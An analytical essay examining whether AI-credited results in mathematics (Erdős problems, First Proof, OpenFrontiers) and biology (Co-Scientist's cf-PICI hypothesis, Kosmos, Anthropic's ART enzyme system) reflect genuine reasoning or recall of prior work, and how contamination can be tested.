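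Feng and colleagues are most suspicious of #1089, which they call "a very likely case" of subconscious plagiarism. The problem asks how many points in $d$-dimensional space are needed to force at least $n$ different distances between them, when $d$ is large. A remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai answers it, though they seem not to have known that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia never opened this paper but mentioned its 1983 sequel many times.

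However, the sequel may have been enough. Aletheia cited the sequel's 1983 theorem that a set of points in $d$ dimensions with only $s$ different distances can contain at most $\binom{d+s}{s}$ points. It then needed an example that comes close to this limit, and used all lists of $d+1$ digits with exactly $s$ ones and the rest zeros. There are $\binom{d+1}{s}$ such lists. Any two of them share between 0 and $s-1$ ones, so there are at most $s$ different distances. For large $d$, the limit and the number of lists are both close to $d^s/s!$, which settles the question. A model that knew the theorem would have needed only this short construction, so it could have found the answer without having seen the 1981 remark.

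The earlier work on #659 is a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer. It contains essentially the same result but doesn't address one arrangement of four points that a full solution has to rule out. Aletheia ruled it out, so if the agent remembered the post, it also completed the argument.

Dates are most helpful for #935. The problem uses the "powerful part" of a number, which is what remains after removing every prime that divides the number only once. For example, the powerful part of 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 is 72. Erdős asked whether the powerful part of $n(n+1)(n+2)$ can be arbitrarily many times larger than $n^2$. Aletheia used whole-number solutions of $x^2 - 8y^2 = 1$ and set $n = 8y^2$, which makes $n+1 = x^2$. Both numbers then equal their own powerful parts, as with 8 and 9 or 288 and 289, so the powerful part of the full product exceeds $n^2$. Aletheia completed the proof by showing that $n+2$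 can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime.

Van Doorn had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, on the page for a nearly identical problem. The post came after the knowledge cutoff of Aletheia's base model, and according to the logs the agent did not visit the page, so Aletheia didn't get the construction from van Doorn. But Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise, and the trick with $x^2 - 8y^2 = 1$ is standard, so the construction could still have come from one of many older sources.

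### The solutions that still count as new

The four remaining solutions are modest. Feng and colleagues judged that none of their original five would make a research paper on its own. For #654, Aletheia placed points on two crossing lines, at distances that are powers of 2 and powers of 3. For #1040, it found a simple counterexample.

Aletheia's answer to #652 follows directly from a published theorem about how often points can lie on curves. The model attributed a version of this theorem to a 1992 paper that the team couldn't find, and it got two exponents wrong. These mistakes suggest that it was remembering the theorem imperfectly rather than reading it from a source. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved the same problem with a more recent theorem.

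Problem #1051 is the best candidate for something more than recall. It asks whether the sum of $1/(a_na_{n+1})$ must be irrational when the whole numbers $a_n$ grow fast enough. Aletheia's proof assumes that the sum is rational and shows that the numbers would have to grow at two incompatible rates. Feng and colleagues saw no obvious earlier argument that inspired the proof, though it uses a classical idea. Mathematicians and AI systems later extended the result in a research paper.

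Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had found even these solutions before and never published them because they seemed unimportant. That would affect who deserves credit but not whether the model recalled the solutions, since a model can't learn a solution that nobody wrote down.

### Problem #728 and the limits of a search

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved #728, a question about when one product of factorials divides another, and Aristotle translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Feng and colleagues, who knew how often such claims fail, still listed it as a new solution found by AI. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also treats #728, unlike #397, as previously open, but describes it as a minor problem solved with known methods.

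The Lean proof shows that the argument is correct. It contributes nothing to the question of whether the argument is new, which depends on a search that found no earlier solution. We can estimate what such a search is worth. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a published solution exists, and $s$ the probability that the search finds it if it does. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a published solution exists is

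$$P(\text{published}\mid\text{none found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+1-\pi}.$$

In the Aletheia study, the agent gave its own solution to eight problems, and solutions to four of them turned out to be in earlier work. This suggests a starting value for $\pi$ of at least about a half for problems of this kind. If $\pi$ is a half and a search finds 80% of existing solutions (an invented figure), a failed search leaves a probability of about 17% that a solution is already in print. If the search finds only half of existing solutions, the probability is about 33%. Further failed searches lower the probability but never bring it to zero.

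Even lists made by experts can be inconsistent. Feng and colleagues mention #281 as a case where earlier work made an announced AI result redundant, but they also list it in the same paper among the problems that AI resolved on its own.

Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the #728 result and co-wrote the Aletheia study, stresses that GPT-5.2 Pro's argument closely follows earlier human ones. The argument appears to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, who later worked on the problem himself. So even if nobody had solved #728 before, the model probably got most of the method from its training data.

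### Who has to prove what

Mossel would say that claims about #728 or #1051 do not justify the word "reasoning". In effect, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model reached a result by reasoning. He cites Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and argues that closed training data prevent this. Developers also update their models, so others can't repeat the experiment, and published accounts often leave out the researchers' prompts and the failed attempts.

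He therefore wants four things to be public before a discovery by an AI system counts as scientifically valid: the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model, and the full record of prompts and answers. Few results meet this standard. The Aletheia study reports its failures in detail and promises the unedited outputs, which is more than most studies do, but Google doesn't publish Gemini's training data.

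Mossel's conclusion is a little too strong. People refuted the claims of novelty for #397 and #935 using a forum page and a comment on a website. So even when the training data are closed, people can use public sources to refute a claim of originality, though they can't convincingly confirm one.

A mathematician might reply that none of this matters much, because a correct proof settles the question wherever it came from. People often rediscover each other's work. For example, Erdős asked a question he had already answered, and Bannai and Bannai answered one without knowing he had asked it. We don't ask mathematicians for a list of everything they have read before we believe they proved a theorem.

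I find the first half of this reply convincing.

The answer to #397 is still correct and available to anyone who needed it, even though a Chinese examiner had it first. The comparison with people is weaker, because human results very rarely turn out to be redundant in this way. Feng and colleagues note that this is partly because a person who solved something this simple wouldn't announce it. Mathematicians can also usually say which papers they relied on, while a model may have learned a proof without retaining who wrote it. A recalled proof is also weak evidence of how an agent will do on unsolved problems.

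Mossel suggests comparing how well models do on older knowledge and on newly derived knowledge. Two projects from 2026 come close to this by controlling when the answers became public.

### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) used ten questions from their own unpublished research. The eleven mathematicians had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less. Most are lemmas, smaller results needed to prove a larger theorem. The answers had never appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum.

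The team posted encrypted answers, published the questions, and released the readable answers about a week later, on 13 February 2026. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including systems that search the web.

They had first tested about 20 questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and kept a question only if the models didn't find an existing answer that the authors had missed. This makes good use of the models' skill at literature search, but it has the same limit as the search for #728. The trials also sent the questions to Google and OpenAI, though the answers stayed private. The team turned off data sharing for training, but Google still keeps conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

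One of the questions shows how much published mathematics can still help. For a polynomial $p$ whose roots $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are all real, define

$$\Phi_n(p) = \sum_i \Big(\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\Big)^2,$$

which is large when the roots are close together. Its reciprocal, $S = 1/\Phi_n$, is large when they are far apart. The authors define a way of combining two polynomials $p$ and $q$ into a third, $r$, and ask whether $S(r)$ is always at least $S(p) + S(q)$. For polynomials of degree two, this takes a few lines. If the two roots are a distance $g$ apart, then $\Phi_2 = 2/g^2$, so $S = g^2/2$. Under this way of combining polynomials, the squares of the gaps simply add up, and the two sides are equal. The inequality also has the same form as Stam's inequality, a classical result in information theory about sums of independent random quantities. A model that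 knows Stam's inequality has good reason to guess "yes" and some idea of how a proof might go. It would still have to find the proof for higher degrees, and that is the part it can't have read.

Anyone attempting the questions also has the hint that a short solution exists.

In the team's own trials, the best public systems struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt at each. Abouzaid and colleagues expected some back-and-forth to improve the answers, but chose not to try it. They call the first batch an experiment rather than a benchmark because it had only ten questions and no grading scheme. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) confirms that the organisers neither enforced rules nor graded the public's solutions, so the first batch gives no success rate.

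The second batch, in mid-2026, was a formal benchmark. The organisers tested four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that call publicly available models, from teams at UCLA, at Princeton, and at ETH Zurich and Aarhus. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the models had to be public by 28 May 2026, and experts refereed the solutions for correctness and quality of exposition. Under these rules, a correct proof can't be a remembered copy of the contributor's proof, but it can still consist of published techniques, as the proof of #728 does.

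### Problems solved after the models' training

Writing such questions takes a lot of work, and mathematicians may produce only a few suitable ones a year. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) instead collected publicly known open problems that somebody later solved. Their Rediscovery-110 contains 110 mathematical questions that were open at the start of 2026 and have solutions dated after 5 January. They included a problem only if its solution settled the question as originally posed and they could find no earlier solution. They removed one problem from an earlier version because its answer was already in the literature.

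Publication dates alone could not rule out that a model had been trained on the solutions. For 55 of the 110 problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and in 46 of those cases the system included an OpenAI model. A later OpenAI model might have been trained on that work before it became public. Yao and colleagues therefore also report results that exclude the problems solved by a model's own family. This precaution is sensible, but it also removes problems that the family is known to be good at, so the resulting rediscovery rate may be too low.

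They tested seven models on 40 of the solved problems under three conditions. In the first, closed-book condition, the agent had no search tool. In the second, it could search only material from before 6 January 2026, and the system checked each result against the page as it looked at the time. This check prevents the leaks through updated pages that Paleka and colleagues found. In the third, the agent could search the live web. An answer counted only if it was a complete Lean proof that two independent programs accepted.

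The agents built on Claude and GPT models had three hours, but typically gave up within minutes when they weren't told to continue. The table shows the results when the system told them to continue until they had a valid proof, ran out of time or stopped making progress. The last column excludes problems that the model's family had solved and those with a solution dated on or before the model's cutoff (or release date, if the developer gives no cutoff).

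| | Closed-book, of 40 | Search before 6 January, of 40 | Live web, of 40 | Closed-book, exposure unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 3 of 30 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 3 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 19 |

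The live-web scores mostly measure search. Including the runs in which agents could stop when they liked, the models solved a problem 181 times with the live web, and in 167 of these cases the agent had opened a page with a solution. Someone who knew only that GPT-6.1-sol had proved 27 recently open problems would badly overestimate what it could do without the published answers. GPT-5's literature finds caused the same confusion, but here it can be measured.

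The agents rarely succeeded in closed-book runs, which had no access to the live web. Three easy problems, which people had solved with short constructions, account for 44 of the 53 successes. The agents solved only one of the 21 problems rated most important, and only once.

In the closed-book tests, the seven models in the table together solved 13 of 133 problems (10%) where exposure was unlikely and 6 of 147 (4%) where it was possible. If recall had contributed much to these successes, we would expect a higher rate where exposure was possible. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the three easy problems were chosen partly for their late solution dates, so most of them fall in the group where exposure was unlikely.

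A more telling case is Erdős problem #152, which a Google DeepMind prover solved. The Lean proof had been public since 3 April 2026, and all seven models have a cutoff or release date in June or later, so any of them could have trained on it. Yet they solved the problem in none of 28 attempts without the live web, compared with 11 of 14 with it. In each successful run with web access, the model first opened the problem's page or its forum thread, which links to the proof. Evidently the models could not reproduce the proof from memory even after it had been online for two months or more, which fits the signs that GPT-5.5 recognises few papers from the year before its cutoff.

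A low score here doesn't always mean that the agent failed to find the idea, because it also had to write the whole proof in Lean within three hours. An agent with a correct argument in ordinary language would still score zero. The successes are easier to interpret. A closed-book proof is decent evidence of reinvention if the problem was first solved after the model's cutoff, by people outside the model's family, and no older solution has been overlooked.

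That last condition affects every test of this kind, including one built on Bloom's own list. In August 2026, Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, selected 68 Erdős problems that were then open. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, and the latest published cutoff of any model tested was in June, before any of the solutions. For its own models' solutions, Epoch AI links to the proof and the full record of the attempt where these are public. If somebody later finds an old paper or a competition problem with the same answer, as happened with #397, readers can compare it with what the model wrote.

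## Biology findings reached before publication

*First Proof* kept its answers private, so we can be fairly confident that no model had read them. Biologists can run a similar test in the months between getting a laboratory result and publishing it. But a biology question usually comes with background papers or data, which may contain much of the answer. So even if a model can't have learned the result in training, we still need to know what the researchers gave it.

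### How cf-PICIs move between species

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Many phages have a protein shell, called a capsid, that holds their DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each tail can attach to only some bacteria, so it largely determines which species the phage can infect.

Phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs) are stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that need a phage to spread. When a suitable phage becomes active in the cell, the PICI copies itself and travels to other bacteria in particles with a capsid and a tail. Most PICIs use phage proteins for both parts, but capsid-forming PICIs (cf-PICIs) make their own capsids and use only the phage's tails.

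Researchers at Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs had spread to so many bacterial species. If a cf-PICI takes its tail from a phage in the same cell, the finished particle should mostly infect bacteria that the phage could already infect. In laboratory experiments, He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) found that cf-PICIs also use the tails of phages from unrelated species. In what the team calls "tail piracy", the capsids can leave the cell without a tail and pick one up outside, which lets them inject their DNA into a different species.

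### What Co-Scientist received and proposed

Before publishing this result, the researchers put the question to Co-Scientist, a system of agents built on Google's Gemini models. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), a scientist first describes a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents then propose hypotheses and others criticise them, with web search available. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in a tournament of simulated debates, and another agent improves them. Co-Scientist does no laboratory work, so its ranking reflects which hypotheses a language model rates as more convincing.

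The researchers asked how cf-PICIs come to exist across bacterial species. They supplied a page of background on PICIs and two published papers, one on the discovery of cf-PICIs and one on finding such elements in bacterial genomes. HEAL Security also reported that the background was already public.

Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, assess the five hypotheses that the system ranked highest. The first was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to extend their range of hosts, which matched the unpublished finding. The other four were broader directions:

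- how cf-PICIs insert themselves into the genomes of new species
- ways of entering a cell that don't depend on the usual phage receptors
- the influence of helper phages and the environment
- transfer by other routes, such as direct contact between bacteria or the small membrane bubbles that they shed

José Penadés, one of the Imperial researchers, told the BBC in February 2025 that all five hypotheses made sense and that his group was now working on one it had never considered. He also said he had asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company told him it did not.

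The commenter in Demski's thread probably had this system in mind when objecting that one of five hypotheses is likely to sound right. The five cover many of the ways DNA could move between bacteria, so finding the answer among them would be weak evidence of insight. But the system ranked the matching hypothesis first. If one of the five had to match and the order were random, this would happen one time in five. The ranking is therefore some evidence of insight, but a single question can't show how reliable it is.

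### The paper that already mentioned tails

The main objection concerns one of the attached papers, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, in which Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, including Penadés, introduced cf-PICIs in 2023. Even the title contains a large part of the hypothesis. *New Scientist* pointed this out in March 2025 and concluded that the system had received everything it needed to find the answer.

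Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. The table lists the pieces.

| Part of the explanation | Status when Co-Scientist ran |
|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make their own capsids and need only tails from phages | In the attached 2023 paper |
| cf-PICIs occur in very different bacteria | In the 2023 paper and implied by the question |
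| The tail largely determines which bacteria a particle can enter | Textbook knowledge |
| cf-PICI capsids can use tails from phages of different species | Unpublished, and the system's first hypothesis |
| The capsids can leave the cell and join a tail outside | Unpublished |

The fourth row is easy to infer from the first three. If a particle needs only a tail from elsewhere, and the tail determines which hosts it can enter, then access to different tails would explain a wide range of hosts. The wording of the question also helped. Forming capsids distinguishes these elements from other PICIs, so asking why *capsid-forming* PICIs are so widespread naturally leads to considering what making a capsid allows them to do.

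The researchers had the same information and had written some of it. According to *New Scientist*, they had thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages in the same cell, and later discovered that the capsids could pick up tails outside the cell. So the step was harder for them than it looks in hindsight. Co-Scientist may have found the answer because it overlooked the restriction that had held the researchers back, not because it had a reason to reject it. As Gottweis and colleagues summarise it, the hypothesis doesn't specify where a capsid would meet a foreign tail, which the researchers had got wrong.

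Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* contrasts the years of work behind the finding with the days Co-Scientist took. Much of that work went into showing that the mechanism exists, which Co-Scientist did not attempt. It would be fairer to compare Co-Scientist's time with the time a biologist needs to suggest the mechanism after reading the 2023 paper.

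Nobody seems to have measured how often human experts would reach the same answer, although it would be easy to do. Researchers could give the same question and papers to phage biologists who haven't heard of the result, and ask each for five ranked hypotheses. If half of them put foreign tails first, Co-Scientist's answer would show that it can do what a competent colleague does. The answer would be much more impressive if none of them did. A second test would run Co-Scientist without attaching the 2023 paper and with the paper blocked from web search. The paper could still be in Gemini's training data, so this test would measure how much the attachment helped, but not whether Co-Scientist could reach the answer with no knowledge of the paper.

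The match still counts as reinvention, provided the finding hadn't reached the training data through a talk or a thesis. But it is a modest case, because the researchers chose the question and the reading material, and both pointed towards tails. Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa also co-wrote the Co-Scientist paper, so people who already knew the answer took part in the test from the start.

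### Kosmos and unpublished data

Co-Scientist's match was a hypothesis, whereas Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, works with data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours, with some agents analysing the data and others searching the literature. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system executes an average of 42,000 lines of code and reads about 1,500 papers per run.

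They present seven discoveries and say that three of them reproduce findings from unpublished or preprinted manuscripts that Kosmos did not access while it ran. But the three differ in how well they exclude recall:

| Subject | Status of the original finding | Could the models have learned it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism in cooled mouse brains | Unpublished at the time of the run | Very unlikely |
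| Making perovskite solar cells | Available as a preprint | Not if the stated cutoff is reliable |
| Patterns in the connections between neurons | Already published | Possibly |

Mitchener and colleagues group the first two as findings that were either unpublished or published after the models' training cutoffs. They describe the third as a published finding that Kosmos reproduced by "independent reasoning", although the finding could have been in the model's training data.

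The mouse study is the clearest of the three. Kamal and colleagues had activated neurons that regulate body temperature, which put mice into a cold, inactive state that protected their brains from injury. They compared six mice that were allowed to cool, five with the same neurons activated that were kept warm, and six controls. Only the mice that cooled had significantly smaller brain injuries. They then measured small molecules in the brains and found signs that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones, which saves energy.

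Kosmos was given these measurements and asked which metabolic changes might explain the protection. It found that nucleotide metabolism, which handles those building blocks, had changed the most. The raw materials for recycling had decreased and the products had increased, so Kosmos also concluded that the brains were recycling. Its estimates of how much the top 15 molecules had changed agreed almost perfectly with the original estimates ($R^2 = 0.998$, where 1 is perfect).

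That agreement is weak evidence that Kosmos can discover things. Both analyses calculated average changes from the same measurements, so they should produce nearly the same numbers. The choice of molecules is more informative because it depends on the analyst's decisions. Nine of Kosmos's top 15 were also in the original list. If the dataset contained 150 molecules (an invented figure), two random lists of 15 would share one or two on average, so nine would be well above chance. But a standard statistical program might do as well, and Mitchener and colleagues don't report that comparison for this case.

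The interpretation required more judgment, but Kosmos's literature agent found earlier papers describing this kind of recycling as an energy-saving response to cold and lack of oxygen. The original researchers had also done much of the conceptual work by designing the experiment to include mice that stayed warm, which separated the effect of cooling from the effect of activating the neurons.

Kosmos went beyond the original analysis by trying to rule out that the brains were making new building blocks. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't settle this, because the measurements show how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it. This fits a wider check in which scientists assessed 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. They judged 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis to be accurate, but only 57.9% of those that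 combined results into an interpretation.

For the solar cells, Kosmos received sensor readings from the factory steps in which a liquid film is spread and then heated. Its task was to find how the conditions affect the cells' efficiency, and it linked the chance of a good cell to temperature and humidity during heating. The original work was available as a preprint, so the claim that Kosmos reached the finding independently depends on the models' training-data cutoffs and on what the literature agents read during the run.

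Every statement in a Kosmos report cites either a paper or the code behind it, so a reader can check whether the report cites the preprint. But an agent could have read the preprint, or another paper that discusses it, without the report citing either. Ruling this out would require a complete list of the papers the agents opened and the abstracts that appeared in their search results. Earlier papers by the same laboratory could also contain part of the finding, as they did for cf-PICIs.

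### The enzyme system that Claude found

In the Co-Scientist and Kosmos cases, the scientists who had made the finding took part in the test. In September 2026, a scientist who was not involved in an AI discovery came forward to say that it matched his unpublished work.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Anthropic said Claude had reached the result "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the prompt asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20.

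One agent noticed a long array of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. The array resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) explains that earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase, and that Anthropic's claim to novelty rests on the repeats and a neighbouring gene. Laboratory tests showed that infected cells copy the repeats into short RNA molecules, but nobody knows what the system does.

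Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of that report, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. It also reports that he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude.

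### Could the drafts have reached the agents?

Telling Claude something in a private conversation doesn't make it available to other copies of Claude, because the model's weights stay the same during the conversation. Anthropic's agents worked from their own prompts. The drafts could have reached those agents only if Anthropic had trained a later model on the conversations, or if a person or a tool had passed the information on.

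Mestre told The New York Times that he was worried about training. According to The Insider, Anthropic answered that Claude had not trained on users' conversations and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them. The company also said that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. This doesn't contradict Mestre, because his work was unpublished. *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, in The Free Press Journal, describes the agent's literature search, which could not have found his work for the same reason.

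Mestre has since said that he isn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and can't show that it did. According to Scripps News, he now thinks it more plausible that the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. If so, the most important question, as with Co-Scientist, is what the agents received at the start and during the search.

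The known part of the prompt didn't mention repeats, but it did specify the enzyme family, which ruled out most of the database. Anthropic's scientists also read the 20 reports and tested the system in the laboratory. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six authors of Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. Their expertise could have influenced which question they asked and which report they pursued, even if they left the search to the agents.

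The model's general knowledge would also have helped. According to Anthropic's announcement, scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. Any current model must have been trained on this story, which would make it more likely to pick out a repeat beside an enzyme that handles DNA. That would be recall of what an interesting pattern looks like, which is very different from recall of ART.

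Independent discovery is also plausible, because groups that search similar databases for similar enzymes will sometimes find the same things. Mestre's group found the system without Anthropic's agents, so people who look in the right place can see the pattern. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

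Mestre says that his group identified the RNA molecules in data from a 2022 experiment, and that these are the same data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. If Claude could have used any of dozens of public datasets, its choice of this one would be some evidence of a connection to the group's work. But anyone checking the repeats would have ended up using these data if no other experiment had measured RNA in the right virus.

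Mestre's dated drafts could show that he was first, but not that Claude learned of the system from him. To investigate that, Anthropic would have to publish the full prompts, the agents' logs and the model version, and say which conversations, if any, went into the model's training. The logs might contain a name Mestre had coined or a laboratory result that nobody could infer from the DNA sequence. Either would be strong evidence of exposure, as the name CWoLa was for GPT-5.

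Someone with access to the model could also test it directly. Mestre could supply sentences from his drafts that state such details, along with equally plausible false versions. If the model consistently assigned higher probability to the true sentences, it was probably trained on the drafts or on something derived from them. Finding no such difference would be weaker evidence that it was not.

Outsiders cannot yet compare the drafts with Anthropic's results or with the model's training data. According to The Insider, Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and switching to other models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before entering unpublished results into such tools. Entering a withheld result into a chatbot could also spoil a later test of a model that relies on that result.
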